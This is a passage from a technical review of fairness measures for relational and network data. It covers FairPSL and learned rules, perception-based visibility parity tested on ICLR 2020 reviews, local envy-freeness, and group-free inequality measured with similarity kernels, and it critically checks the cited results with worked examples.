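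The overall gain in the first dataset is odd because accuracy within each group hardly changed. It could come from ranking authors in different groups more accurately relative to one another, as one would hope if PSL had been placing protected students too low. But the overall figure is identical to the one for non-students, so a copying error is possible. With one small dataset per setting and no margins of error, none of these differences is strong evidence.

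*A Declarative Approach to Fairness in Relational Domains* (Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor, 2019), a later version, studies performance reviews. Each employee has a label, A or B, and may judge colleagues with the other label more harshly. The protected group is employees whose direct and indirect managers all have the other label. The paper uses seven artificial datasets of 100 employees each. At one extreme, nobody thinks well of a qualified colleague with the other label. At the other, everybody thinks well of unqualified colleagues with their own label. An unbiased dataset lies between them. Accuracy was similar with and without the fairness constraint in all seven datasets, and slightly better with it in the two with the strongest favouritism. This time Farnadi and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these settings at least".

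Zhang and Ramesh (2020), in *Learning Fairness-Aware Relational Structures*, found a clearer loss of predictive performance. They generated similar paper-review data with the 50% and 90% setting, where the 2018 experiment apparently showed a gain, and averaged the results over several splits of the data (cross-validation). FairPSL cut the risk difference from 0.28 to 0.0005, but AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.789.

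### Learning the rules

FairPSL uses rules written by a person, and constraining the results does not remove any bias in those rules. Zhang and Ramesh's system, Fair-A3SL, learns the rules from data instead. It builds each rule one atom at a time, and when a set of rules is complete, it fits their weights and runs inference under the RD, RR and RC constraints. The system then receives a reward based on how well the set explains the data, minus penalties for having many or long rules, and learns by trial and error to build sets with higher rewards. The reward can also penalise violations of equalized odds, but equalized odds cannot be a constraint on inference, because checking error rates requires the true outcomes, which are unknown for new predictions.

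The learned rules are readable, so a person can inspect them for bias. Zhang and Ramesh also tried the system on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Without fairness constraints, the system learned a rule that being African American implies reoffending, while with them it learned rules about age, time in jail and criminal record. This data has no network ties, and the protected group is defined by race rather than by relations, so the test is better evidence about the learning method than about relational fairness.

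On the paper-review data, the unconstrained learner reached an AUC of 0.854. Fair-A3SL reached 0.804 without the equalized odds penalty, 0.812 with a mild one and 0.740 with a strong one. The mild version was more accurate than FairPSL and had a much smaller gap in true positive rates, 0.01 compared with 0.13. Zhang and Ramesh say that their system achieves fairness without compromising performance, which holds in comparison with FairPSL but not with the unconstrained learner.

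No hand-written rule in the paper-review program uses affiliation. The organisers suspect reviewers of undervaluing some students, but the program estimates quality as if reviewers treated everyone alike, and the constraint then corrects the result. The organisers could instead write their suspicion into the program. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2026) do this in *ProbLog4Fairness*, using another logical language and rules such as "bias causes the refusal of 10% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods". A classifier trained through such rules learns to predict the unbiased outcome, and nobody has to choose a fairness measure. In their tests, it preserved group differences that did not come from bias, which a parity constraint would have removed. The method requires a reasonable estimate of how strong the bias is, and they tested it only with yes/no attributes of individuals,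 in tables and images. The language would also allow rules about relations, such as a student's institute or a worker's supervisor.

### Is the pattern just another attribute?

A sceptic can object that a discriminative pattern adds nothing to group fairness. For each worker, a database query can check whether an older male supervises them and store the answer in a new column. "Has an older male supervisor" is then an ordinary attribute, and demographic parity applies to it.

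Data scientists routinely convert relations into columns of a single table, a step called propositionalization. *Neural RELAGGS* (Pensel and Kramer, 2022) illustrates it with a query that is true of every person who has a parent with a cat. Having a supervisor who is older and male is a condition of the same logical form. *Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (2025) defines a protected group by combining conditions on the columns of a single table, so the supervisor condition fits that definition once it has its own column.

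The objection is correct about the fairness criterion. Once the decisions are fixed and group membership is known, the column gives the same RD, RR and RC as the pattern. The convexity theorem strengthens the objection, because it requires every atom in F1 and F2 to be known and either true or false. So whenever Farnadi and colleagues can guarantee an efficient solution, someone could have computed the column beforehand.

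Flattening a database into one table destroys information, as *Transformers Meet Relational Databases* (2024) and others argue, but the supervisor column still contains everything this criterion needs.

The reply is stronger when applied to making the predictions. In the second dataset above, AUC for non-students fell from 0.877 to 0.829 under a constraint that compares only students. If the program had predicted each author's result separately, the constraint could not have affected non-students. An auditor who has only the new column would see that the two groups of students now fare equally well, but could not trace the effect on everyone else.

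Salimi and colleagues show that carelessly converting relational data into a single table can produce badly wrong estimates when people influence one another. An author's prestige can affect their co-authors' scores because they share papers. In artificial data on 10,000 authors and 75,000 papers, prestige raised scores by exactly 1.00 at conferences where reviewers saw the authors' names. Simply joining all the tables into one gave an estimate of 0.54, while the researchers' own method gave estimates between 1.01 and 1.12. Their method also ends with a single table, which has one row per author and includes summaries of the author's collaborators, such as their average prestige. It selects these summaries using an explicit account of what influences what. A flat table can therefore be good enough, but choosing its columns requires the relational model that the sceptic hoped to avoid.

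The conversion also fails when group membership is uncertain. Suppose the first conference has ten more student authors with no recorded affiliation, and refuses them all. If none are at a top institute, the risk difference is 0.26, and if all are, it is 0.13. No query can fill in the column, so someone has to infer the missing ties. Membership can also depend on the decisions themselves, as when a firm decides everyone's promotion at once and the group is "employees whose supervisor does not get promoted".

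In these cases relational fairness goes beyond ordinary group fairness, but FairPSL's guarantee no longer holds. Inferring memberships and decisions together is also risky, because the program could satisfy the constraint by assigning refused students to the unprotected group, without accepting any more students.

### Choosing the pattern

Even when a single column is enough to define a group, someone must choose which column to compute. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with two ordinary attributes. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women.

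Groups defined by ties can hide a disparity in the same way. Suppose a firm has 100 women and 100 men, and half of each group have a male supervisor and half a female one. The firm promotes 30 of every 50 people whose supervisor is of their own sex and 10 of every 50 whose supervisor is not. It therefore promotes 40% of women and 40% of men, and 40% of the people under supervisors of either sex. The disparity appears only in a pattern that combines the worker's sex with the supervisor's. Among people with a male supervisor, the firm promotes 60% of the men and 20% of the women.

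Checking every pattern is impractical. Kearns and colleagues count about a thousand possible groups from ten protected attributes. Adding the same ten attributes for each person's supervisor gives about a million, and a pattern can also include the supervisor's supervisor. They prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, although it often works in practice with standard learning methods. They also point out that no imperfect classifier can be fair to every possible group, since one such group is the people it misclassified. A detailed network makes groups like this easier to describe, because few people have exactly the same ties.

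Farnadi and colleagues assume that the user already has a pattern, and leave automatic discovery to future work. Sasaki and Karras's *Mining Path Association Rules in Large Property Graphs* (2024) presents a method that could help by searching a network for frequent regularities along paths, such as "men tend to follow someone with a given level of education". In Pokec, a social network with 1.7 million members, they found 671 rules linking a member's gender to the education of the people they follow, and concluded that men are more likely to have friends who state their education. Their totals do not clearly support this. Added up over all rules, there are more matches for women (about 467,000) than for men (about 297,000), although the two groups are almost the same size. A frequent pattern is also not necessarily unfair, and a search that ignores rules with fewer than 500 matches will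 miss small groups.

A pattern that defines a protected group should come with a reason to suspect that the tie affects decisions, such as evidence that supervisors favour people like themselves. It also needs careful wording. In the 2019 work, the protected group is employees whose managers all have the other label. The head of the firm has no managers and so belongs to the group by default. Employees lower down have more managers above them and are excluded if even one has the same label as they do. If labels are random and equally common, the protected group contains on average half of the people directly below the head but only an eighth of those three levels down. Comparing protected and unprotected employees therefore partly means comparing senior and junior staff.

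The paper-review pattern compares students only with other students, so it cannot detect a rule that counts against all of them. Fair-A3SL learned one such rule under its fairness constraints, which makes a positive summary less likely when a well-reviewed paper has a student author.

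## Fairness as comparison with neighbours

Discriminative patterns use ties to define the groups being compared. Ties also affect which outcomes people see, and therefore whether they think their own outcome was fair. According to equity theory, from social psychology, people compare what they receive with what they think they should receive, an expectation based partly on looking at friends, relatives and colleagues. Masrour and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for yes/no decisions, and Charpentier studied how network structure affects the result.

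### The perception function

Let Y(v) be 1 if person v merits a favourable decision and 0 if not, and let Ŷ(v) be the decision v gets. The peer expectation E(v) is the share of favourable decisions among those neighbours of v who have the same Y as v. People who merit a promotion compare themselves only with neighbours who also merit one, and people who don't merit one compare themselves with others who don't. The perception function is

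f(v) = 1 if E(v) ≤ Ŷ(v), and f(v) = 0 otherwise,

where 1 means that v perceives the decision as fair.

E(v) is a share and cannot exceed 1, so anyone with a favourable decision counts as satisfied, even if they did nothing to merit it. A rejected person has Ŷ(v) = 0 and counts as satisfied only if E(v) is 0, meaning no comparable neighbour succeeded. A rejected applicant with one successful peer out of fifty therefore counts as equally dissatisfied as one whose fifty peers all succeeded. If a rejected person has no comparable neighbours, the formula divides zero by zero. The natural convention is to set E(v) to 0, which makes that person satisfied.

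Masrour and colleagues justify the function with four axioms. The first three compare two possible sets of decisions about the same people:

- Locality: if v and all of v's neighbours get the same decisions in both sets, v's perception is the same in both.
- Monotonicity: if only v's own decision changes, from no to yes, v's perception does not get worse.
- Neighbourhood expectation: if v's decision stays the same and some neighbours' decisions change from no to yes, v's perception does not improve.
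- Homogeneity: two people have the same perception if their neighbourhoods match person for person and tie for tie, including everyone's decision, merit and recorded attributes.

The perception function satisfies all four axioms, but so do many others, including one that labels every decision fair and f(v) = Ŷ(v), which ignores the neighbours. The axioms rule out some strange functions, but comparing people with the average of their peers has to be justified by equity theory.

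### Fairness visibility

The fairness visibility of a group is the average of f(v) over its members, which is the share who perceive their decision as fair. Visibility parity requires this share to be equal across the groups defined by the protected attribute. Since everyone with a favourable decision perceives it as fair, a group's visibility is its acceptance rate plus the share of its members who were rejected and have no successful peer in their neighbourhood. The name is a little misleading, because visibility is higher when fewer rejected members can see a successful peer.

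In the office from the first section, for example, Ada, Bea and Cleo all know one another, and Cleo knows Dan, who knows Ed, who knows Finn. Suppose all six deserve promotion but the firm promotes only Bea and Cleo, two of the three women and none of the men.

| Radius | Visibility, women | Visibility, men | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | Ada, Dan |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | Ada, Dan, Ed |
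| 3 or more | 67% | 0% | Ada, Dan, Ed, Finn |

The firm promoted no men, but visibility parity still holds at radius 1 because Ed and Finn don't know anyone who was promoted. At radius 3, visibility equals the promotion rate in both groups.

Masrour and colleagues prove that this happens in any connected network, meaning one in which a route leads from each person to every other. The proof has three steps:

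1. Widening the radius only adds people to a neighbourhood. It can reveal a successful peer to a rejected person but never hide one, so visibility can only fall or stay the same.
2. In a connected network, everyone's neighbourhood eventually contains the whole population.
3. If at least one person succeeded in each merit class (Y = 1 and Y = 0), every rejected person now sees a successful peer and is dissatisfied. Then f(v) = Ŷ(v) for everyone, and a group's visibility is its acceptance rate.

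From that radius on, visibility parity and demographic parity are the same condition.

The requirement in the third step has odd consequences. If the firm promotes nobody, nobody has a successful peer, and visibility is 100% at every radius although the promotion rate is zero. In a small population this can also happen by chance. If five equally deserving applicants each have an independent 20% chance of success, the probability that all fail is 33%. Even if everyone sees everyone, expected visibility is 20% + 33% = 53%.

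A perfect classifier can also satisfy visibility parity without satisfying demographic parity. It accepts everyone with Y = 1 and nobody with Y = 0, so a rejected person never sees a comparable person accepted. Every group therefore has a visibility of 100%, even if the groups have different rates of Y = 1 and demographic parity fails as a result. Allowing a perfect classifier is an advantage of visibility parity.

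### Peer review at ICLR 2020

Masrour and colleagues tested the measure on ICLR 2020, a major machine learning conference that publishes its reviews and decisions on the website OpenReview. Authors submitted 2,594 papers and withdrew 382, and the conference accepted 687 of the remaining 2,212. Masrour and colleagues treated a paper as acceptable (Y = 1) if its average rating from reviewers was above 5. They chose this cut-off because it makes 706 papers acceptable, close to the number accepted. They ran the comparison once with each of two protected attributes, which were whether a paper had an author among 500 highly cited machine learning researchers and whether it had an author from one of ten top-ranked universities.

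| | Papers | Accepted | Accepted, rating above 5 | Accepted, rating 5 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 272 | 39.3% | 94 of 106 (88.7%) | 13 of 166 (7.8%) |
| No famous author | 1,940 | 29.9% | 495 of 600 (82.5%) | 85 of 1,340 (6.3%) |
| Top university | 573 | 39.1% | 190 of 211 (90.0%) | 34 of 362 (9.4%) |
| No top university | 1,639 | 28.2% | 399 of 495 (80.6%) | 64 of 1,144 (5.6%) |

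They conclude that the decisions favoured famous authors and top universities. The evidence that they favoured famous authors is fairly weak. If the conference had accepted these authors' papers at the same rates as other papers in the same rating class, it would still have accepted 36.0% of them. About two-thirds of the gap in acceptance rates therefore comes from better ratings, and the rest amounts to about nine papers, which could be due to chance. The difference for top universities is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratings could also be biased, in which case Y would hide some of the unfairness.

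In the network, two papers have a tie if they share an author or if their authors have worked together before. There are 36,097 ties, and the average paper has about 33. Masrour and colleagues put the average degree at around 16, but that is the number of ties divided by the number of papers, which counts each tie for only one of the two papers it connects.

At radius 1, most papers with a famous author failed the perception test, even though they had a higher acceptance rate than other papers, most of which passed. The failures were mainly low-rated papers that the conference had rejected. Among rejected papers, about 10% of those with famous authors had a peer expectation near zero, compared with more than 40% of the others. If those expectations were exactly zero, visibility was about 45% for papers with famous authors and 58% for the rest.

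Masrour and colleagues attribute this to degree. Papers by famous authors have more ties, which they say raises the peer expectation. But the expectation is an average, so having more neighbours does not by itself raise it, though it does make an average of exactly zero less likely. The conference accepted 98 low-rated papers, or 4.4% of all papers. If ties were random, a rejected low-rated paper with 5 ties would have a 20% chance of a tie to at least one of those 98, and a paper with 50 ties would have a 90% chance. Authors with many collaborators therefore almost always have a grievance under this formula, however well the conference treats them. Famous authors' collaborators may also have had more success, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

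In *Fairness in Social Network Analysis*, Masrour Shalmani (2021) widens the radius from 1 to 5. Visibility fell in both groups, but faster for papers without famous authors, which had the lower visibility at larger radii. For universities, a radius of 2 was enough to show which group the decisions favoured. The network is not connected, so some rejected papers have no path to a successful peer, and visibility does not fall all the way to the acceptance rates.

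Masrour and colleagues recommend a wider radius to correct misleading results at radius 1. It does correct them, but only by bringing the measure closer to demographic parity, which can be calculated from acceptance rates without a network. The right radius also depends on which decisions submitting authors notice, and running the analysis at radius 4 doesn't change that. They could look up every decision on OpenReview, but they may have compared themselves only with people they know. Masrour and colleagues didn't ask them, and instead calculated their perceptions from the formula. Using papers as nodes creates another problem. If an author submits two low-rated papers and the conference accepts one, the formula treats that acceptance as grounds for resentment about the other.

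Masrour Shalmani also examined what happens when a ranking method tries to satisfy everyone. Each paper gets a score instead of a yes or no, and its authors expect at least a weighted average of the neighbouring papers' scores, in which similar papers count for more. Everyone is satisfied only if all papers in each connected part of the network have the same score. If scores differ within a part, some paper with the lowest score there has a higher-scoring neighbour and no lower-scoring one, so its authors expect more than it received. Yes/no decisions about equally deserving people have a similar limit. A rejected person with a tie to a successful one is dissatisfied, so a selective process can satisfy everyone only if no such ties exist.

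A ranking built this strictly around satisfaction is of little use. On the 2020 data, Masrour Shalmani measured average precision, roughly the share of top-ranked papers that the conference accepted, averaged over lists of different lengths. A method that put perception first scored 0.31, about what a random order would score when the conference accepts 31% of papers. A method that balanced perception against reviewers' ratings and group parity scored 0.91.

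### Degree, homophily and clustering

Charpentier's paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Network Science* in 2026. It leaves out merit, so people compare themselves with all their neighbours. They can compare chances as well as outcomes, so someone with a 60% chance of acceptance is satisfied if their neighbours' chances average 60% or less.

The clearest result concerns degree. It builds on the friendship paradox, the finding that people's friends tend to have more friends than they do, because popular people appear in many friendship circles. If popular people are also more successful, success looks more common than it is. Let d(v) be a person's degree and x(v) their outcome or chance. Counting each person once for every tie they have, the average seen along edges is

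Σ d(v)·x(v) / Σ d(v) = mean of x + Cov(d, x) / mean of d.

The covariance Cov(d, x) is positive when well-connected people do better, and the average seen along edges then exceeds the true average.

Suppose five people form a star, with one accepted person at the centre tied to four rejected people who have no other ties. The true acceptance rate is 0.2. The centre has degree 4 and the others have degree 1, so the rate along edges is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 8 = 0.5. In the second form of the formula, the covariance of degree and acceptance is 0.48 and the mean degree is 1.6, which gives the same rate, 0.2 + 0.48/1.6 = 0.5.

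The preprint wrongly treats this figure as the average of the rates that individuals see. That average is 0.8, because each of the four outer people sees a rate of 1 and the centre sees 0. The journal version corrects the error and applies the formula only to the average along edges.

The star also shows how perceptions can differ when acceptance rates are equal. If the person at the centre is accepted, only that person is satisfied. If one of the outer four is accepted instead, everyone except the person at the centre is satisfied. If one group formed the first star and another group formed the second, both would have an acceptance rate of 20%, so demographic parity would hold, but their visibility would be 20% and 80% respectively.

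Charpentier's main claim is that homophily widens the gap in perceived fairness between groups even under demographic parity, but the derivation in the preprint does not support it. Take two groups of equal size whose members have a 60% and a 40% chance of acceptance. Without homophily, everyone's neighbours have an average chance of 50%, so the first group's chance is 10 points above its neighbours' average and the second's is 10 points below. At a homophily index of 0.5, three-quarters of each person's ties are within their own group. The neighbours' average is then 55% for the first group and 45% for the second, so both differences shrink to 5 points. In the preprint's algebra, the gap is proportional to 1 − 4ρ·π_A·π_B, which falls as homophily rises. Here ρ is the homophily index, and π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population. Under demographic parity, both groups have the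 same average chance, so the leading term disappears, as Charpentier acknowledges in a remark. Any remaining gap has to come from something else, such as differences in who holds the ties.

The preprint supports the claim with simulations of 400 people in two groups of equal size. Each person's score is 70% a group component, which averages 2/3 in one group and 1/3 in the other, and 30% a component that rises with degree, plus noise. These settings build in a gap of about 23 percentage points between the groups, although the preprint describes the overall gap as close to zero. The simulations therefore cannot show what happens under demographic parity. In the journal version, Charpentier acknowledges that the simulations do not impose parity. The perceived gap there rises at low and moderate homophily but can shrink at high homophily, when few people see anyone from the other group. The shrinking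 fits the calculation above, but the rise is hard to reconcile with it.

The third result concerns clustering, the tendency of a person's neighbours to know one another. The preprint argues that if everyone's degree stays the same, more clustering makes perceptions more uniform because neighbourhoods overlap, but this isn't true in general. Suppose six people sit in a ring, each tied to the person on either side, and the three accepted people sit together. One person sees an acceptance rate of 0, four see 1/2 and one sees 1. Suppose the ties instead form two triangles, one of the accepted people and one of the rejected. Everyone still has two ties and clustering has gone from none to complete, but three people see a rate of 1 and three see 0, so perceptions are much less uniform. The journal version adds the assumption that what people see in the more clustered network is a mixture of what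 they saw before. The result then follows, but clustering does not guarantee that the assumption holds.

### Envy between neighbours

Theorists of fair division had studied a similar restriction to neighbours several years earlier. Their standard problem is to divide a cake, which stands for any divisible good, among people who value different parts of it. In the usual version, a division is envy-free if nobody would prefer anyone else's piece. Abebe, Kleinberg and Parkes (2016), in *Fair Division via Social Comparison*, place the people in a network and define two local conditions:

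- Local envy-freeness: each person values their own piece at least as much as the piece of any neighbour.
- Local proportionality: each person values their own piece at least as much as the average of their neighbours' pieces.

The first condition implies the second, which matches the peer expectation more closely. When the good is a yes/no decision that everybody wants, the two are equivalent, because under both, no rejected person can have a successful neighbour. They then require f(v) = 1 for everyone, with everyone in one merit class.

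When people divide a good such as a cake, removing ties from their network can never create envy, so a division that is envy-free among all people is also locally envy-free. But a proportional division may not be locally proportional, because someone may value their own piece below the average of their neighbours' pieces. In one of Abebe and colleagues' examples, four people sit in a ring. The first values their own piece at 1/4 of the cake, which is a proportional share, and values the others' pieces at 1/4, 0 and 1/2. The person opposite holds the worthless piece, so the two neighbours' pieces average 3/8, which is more than the first person's share. Abebe and colleagues prove that for any two different connected networks of the same people, some division is locally proportional on one and not on the other. A verdict based on an average of neighbours can therefore depend on which ties an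 analyst recorded.

Local criteria are also easy to satisfy in bad ways. In a network without ties, every division is locally envy-free. If ties have a direction, so that one person can see another's piece without being seen, a division that gives the whole cake to someone nobody observes is locally envy-free.

Abebe and colleagues show that local envy-freeness can greatly reduce the total value people get, even in a sparse network. For every connected network with two-way ties, there are preferences for which the total falls by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √n, where n is the number of people. In their construction, about √n specialists each want one particular slice of a cake, and everyone else cares only about the amount of cake. Total value is highest when each specialist gets the whole of their slice. But a specialist's neighbour would then envy the large piece and must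 get at least as much, as must that neighbour's neighbour, and so on through the network.

In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah relax envy-freeness by averaging over groups instead of limiting comparisons to neighbours. They note that if everyone wants a loan, a bank can prevent all envy only by granting every application or none. They therefore require only that no group prefer, on average, another group's outcomes to its own. Demographic parity and equalized odds are special cases of this requirement. It leaves individual grievances in place, but it always exposes a group that gets nothing, which comparing only neighbours can miss.

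### Contentment under segregation

The most serious objection to judging fairness by perception is that segregation can make people content with discrimination. In the two triangles above, the rejected people know only one another, so all six are satisfied. If the triangles were two ethnic groups, the decision maker would have accepted everyone in one and nobody in the other, and visibility parity would still hold. An organisation could improve its score by keeping rejected applicants away from successful ones or by forbidding staff to discuss their pay.

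An experiment on inequality suggests that people react in roughly this way. In *Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization*, Tsvetkova, Olsson and Galesic (2025) assigned 1,440 people to groups of 24. In each group, nine people chosen at random started with about 200 points and fifteen with about 20. Each participant saw the scores of eight others and voted on a tax rate. The median vote set the rate, and the group shared the revenue equally, so a tax of 100% would have given everyone about 88 points. Each group voted three times.

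When poor participants saw only other poor participants, groups chose the lowest taxes. The poor ended up poorer than in any other condition but were still satisfied. When six of the eight people they saw were rich, many poor participants voted for a 100% tax. They ended up relatively well off, but were among the least satisfied with their own scores and with the fairness of the final distribution. All participants had been told the range of starting scores in the whole group, so even the poor who saw only each other knew that others had started with far more.

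Tsvetkova and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for the psychology behind the perception function than the ICLR study, because they asked people how they felt. It also strengthens the objection, since the satisfied participants were the worst off. It is a limited test of discrimination, however, because chance assigned the starting scores, whereas someone rejected by an employer may suspect prejudice. Participants also brought existing opinions about taxation to the experiment.

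Masrour and colleagues warn that someone could exploit the measure to mislead people into thinking decisions are fair. Charpentier replies that perceived fairness supplements criteria for outcomes rather than replaces them, and rejects using segregation or restricting information to reduce perceived unfairness. On this view, perceptions matter in their own right because people who feel unfairly treated may lose trust in an institution or stop taking part in it.

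The reply is convincing as long as visibility is used only as a description. It doesn't support making visibility parity a target, because the easiest ways to reach that target are the ones Charpentier rejects. Visibility is most informative when reported alongside the acceptance rate. The difference between the two is the share of a group that was rejected and has no successful peer in view. In the approximate ICLR figures, this difference was 6 percentage points for papers with famous authors and 28 for the others. A large difference doesn't prove discrimination, but it identifies a group from which an institution should expect few complaints even if its decisions are unfair.

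## Measuring inequality across a network without group labels

Judging decisions by what people see among their neighbours can miss discrimination when rejected people know only one another. Liu and colleagues treat such a cluster as a warning sign. If favourable decisions are concentrated in one part of a homophilous network, some group may be getting less than its share, even if nobody has recorded group membership. Their measure, group-free inequality, quantifies this concentration using only the decisions and the ties.

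### Why group labels may be missing

Measuring demographic parity requires a record of each person's group, and many decision makers don't have one. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the reasons. EU data protection law restricts the collection of data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs. Under US consumer credit rules, lenders are generally expected to treat groups fairly without asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. People also withhold such information. Some job applicants hide their gender in fields dominated by the opposite sex, and only 14% of teenage users on Meta share their complete profiles.

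Existing group labels may be too coarse. Checking race and sex separately can miss unfairness to black women, as in Kearns and colleagues' example, and some disadvantaged groups don't appear in discrimination law.

One common substitute for group labels is a proxy. For example, an analyst can guess people's race from their names and addresses, then apply an ordinary group criterion to the guesses. A weak proxy can make the bias look larger or smaller than it is. Another approach, named after the philosopher John Rawls, improves results for whichever people the model serves worst. According to the survey, these people may just be the cases the model got wrong, rather than members of a disadvantaged community.

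### Splitting inequality into two parts

Group-free inequality builds on an index that economists use for incomes. For a list of outcomes x,

I(x) = variance of x / (mean of x)²

The index is 0 when everyone has the same outcome. It stays the same if all outcomes double, and it falls when a better-off person gives a little to a worse-off one. The general formula in Liu and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of one half, which their worked examples leave out. All values below also leave it out.

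For any division of the population into groups, the index splits exactly into two parts:

- The between-group part is the index after replacing each person's outcome with the average of their group.
- The within-group part is the average variance inside the groups, weighted by group size, divided by the squared mean of the whole population.

In the six-person office, the firm promotes Bea and Cleo but not Ada, Dan, Ed or Finn. The mean outcome is 1/3 and the variance is 2/9, so total inequality is 2. The promotion rate is 2/3 for the women and 0 for the men. Replacing each person's outcome with their group's rate leaves the mean at 1/3 and reduces the variance to 1/9, so the between-group part is 1. The remaining 1 comes from differences among the women, since the firm promotes none of the men. Group fairness concerns only the between-group part.

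The better-known Gini coefficient does not allow this split. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) cites a result by the economist Anthony Shorrocks that the generalized entropy indices, and rescaled versions of them, are the only scale-free indices that one can calculate from the inequality, mean and size of each subgroup. The index above is a generalized entropy index.

The index depends on the ratio between groups' promotion rates, so promoting 60% of one half of the staff and 40% of the other gives the same between-group value, 0.04, as promoting 6% and 4%. It also weights groups by size. If a firm promotes nobody from a group that makes up 5% of its staff and treats everyone else alike, the value is only 1/0.95 − 1, or about 0.05, hardly more than the 0.04 for the 60% and 40% rates. Liu and colleagues mention giving extra weight to small groups but don't try it.

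### Replacing groups with similarity

Without labels, nobody can calculate group averages. Group-free inequality instead gives each person an average over the whole population in which similar people count for more:

1. Give every pair of people i and j a similarity S(i, j) of at least 0.
2. Divide each similarity by the total for its column: K(i, j) = S(i, j) / Σₖ S(k, j). The resulting table K is the similarity kernel.
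3. Calculate each person's smoothed outcome, A(i) = Σⱼ K(i, j)·y(j) / Σⱼ K(i, j), where y(j) is the decision about person j.
4. Calculate the index for the smoothed outcomes, counting person i with weight Σⱼ K(i, j).

The second step gives each person's decision the same total influence on the averages, so the overall mean doesn't change. Liu and colleagues prove that total inequality then still splits exactly into a between part and a within part.

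If the kernel encodes the true groups, the result is the ordinary between-group inequality. In the office example, that kernel is 1/3 for every same-sex pair (including each person paired with themselves) and 0 for every mixed pair. Each woman's smoothed outcome is 2/3, each man's is 0, and the index is 1, as before.

Similarities taken from a real network are less clear-cut. Suppose three-quarters of each person's weight goes to their own sex and a quarter to the other. The women's smoothed outcome falls to 1/2 and the men's rises to 1/6. The measured inequality is then 0.25, a quarter of the true value, even though the promotions haven't changed.

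A single value is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A result of 0.25 could come from severe inequality measured with a kernel that mixes the groups heavily, or from milder inequality measured with one that mixes them less. Comparing two sets of decisions on the same network is safer, but even that becomes difficult over time because websites influence who connects with whom. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) distinguishes the homophily that people choose from what recommendations and network feedback add to it, and argues that a single snapshot cannot separate them. If a site kept recommending contacts of the same sex until the weight on one's own group reached 90%, the measured inequality in the office would rise from 0.25 to 0.64 with no change in who was promoted.

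In individual fairness, similarity stands for merit. Here it stands for group membership, and favourable decisions should reach people who are dissimilar.

### Getting similarity from ties

Liu and colleagues usually calculate similarity with Laplacian eigenmaps, a standard method that gives each person u a vector z(u) of d coordinates. The method minimises the sum of ‖z(u) − z(v)‖² over all tied pairs, so tied people end up close together. A constraint prevents it from placing everyone at the same point. The similarity of two people is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, rescaled so that the lowest similarity in the network is 0 and the highest is 1.

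With d = 1, each of the six colleagues gets a single number, which is positive for Ada, Bea and Cleo and negative for Dan, Ed and Finn. The cosine is 1 for two numbers with the same sign and −1 otherwise, so after rescaling every similarity is 1 or 0. The method has separated the women from the men without data about sex, and the measured inequality equals the true value of 1.

With d = 2, Cleo now has a similarity of 0.74 with Dan and only 0.56 with Ada, and the measured inequality drops to about 0.27. Six people are too few to test the method fairly, but the example shows that the choice of d affects the result. In artificial networks with clear blocks of 100 people, Liu and colleagues found that the kernel largely recovered 16 blocks with only 8 dimensions.

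Choosing d is awkward for an organisation without group labels. In tests on spreading information through a network, the researchers reported results for the value of d that most reduced inequality between the true groups, and finding that value requires knowing the groups. They add that other values did about as well, and that an organisation can also choose d from the structure of the network.

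### Ties that have nothing to do with the protected group

People also form ties because they share a hobby, a neighbourhood or a level of ability. Liu and colleagues calculate how far such irrelevant ties can distort the measure in a simple case. The protected attribute divides the population into two equal halves, half of all people receive a favourable decision, and each irrelevant trait also divides the population into groups of equal size. Let T be the true inequality, p the strength of similarity due to the protected attribute and q the strength due to irrelevant traits. Their bound is

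(p/(p+q))² · T ≤ measured value ≤ T + (q/(p+q))² · (1 − T)

Suppose a lender accepts 60% of one half and 40% of the other, so T = 0.04, and irrelevant ties are as strong as relevant ones (p = q). The bound then runs from 0.01 to 0.28. Because the ties are equally strong, each person's smoothed outcome is halfway between the acceptance rate of their own group and that of the people who share their irrelevant trait.

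The index is at the lower end of its range when the irrelevant ties connect everyone equally. The second rate is then 50% for everyone, the smoothed outcomes are 55% and 45%, and the index is (0.05/0.5)² = 0.01.

The upper end occurs when the irrelevant trait coincides with the decision, for example if all accepted applicants belong to one tennis club and all rejected applicants to another. The smoothed outcomes are then 80% for accepted applicants and 30% for rejected ones in the favoured half, and 70% and 20% in the other half. The variance is 0.07, and dividing by 0.5² gives 0.28. With the true groups as the kernel, a value of 0.28 would require acceptance rates of about 76% and 24%.

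Okafor's model of referrals makes the upper case more plausible. In the model, able workers tend to know other able workers, so a firm that promoted people purely for ability would score badly on group-free inequality even if it treated every protected group equally.

The lower limit of 0.01 is slightly wrong, because an irrelevant trait can pull against the protected attribute. Suppose each half has 120 people, and the lender still accepts 60% of one and 40% of the other:

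| | Live in the city | Accepted | Live outside | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured half | 30 | 24 | 90 | 48 |
| Other half | 90 | 42 | 30 | 6 |

The acceptance rate is 55% in the city, where most of the disadvantaged half live, and 45% outside it. If living in the same area creates ties as strong as sharing the protected attribute does, the smoothed outcomes move closer together and the index falls to 0.0075. This example contradicts the proof's assumption that nothing can lower the index more than spreading similarity evenly over everyone.

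The bound also assumes that someone can identify which traits are irrelevant. Liu and colleagues see their measure's ability to cover groups missing from discrimination law as an advantage. For the same reason, the measure cannot distinguish an unrecognised minority from an ordinary social group, such as a tennis club.

### Spreading favourable labels across two networks

Liu and colleagues tested the measure on four public networks whose members have known group labels, which they used only for evaluation and tuning. Assortativity is the correlation between the attributes of people at the two ends of a tie. It is 1 if every tie connects members of the same group and around 0 if ties form regardless of group.

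| Network | People or blogs | Ties | Groups | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs, US political blogs from 2004 | 1,222 | 19,024 | 2 political camps | 0.81 |
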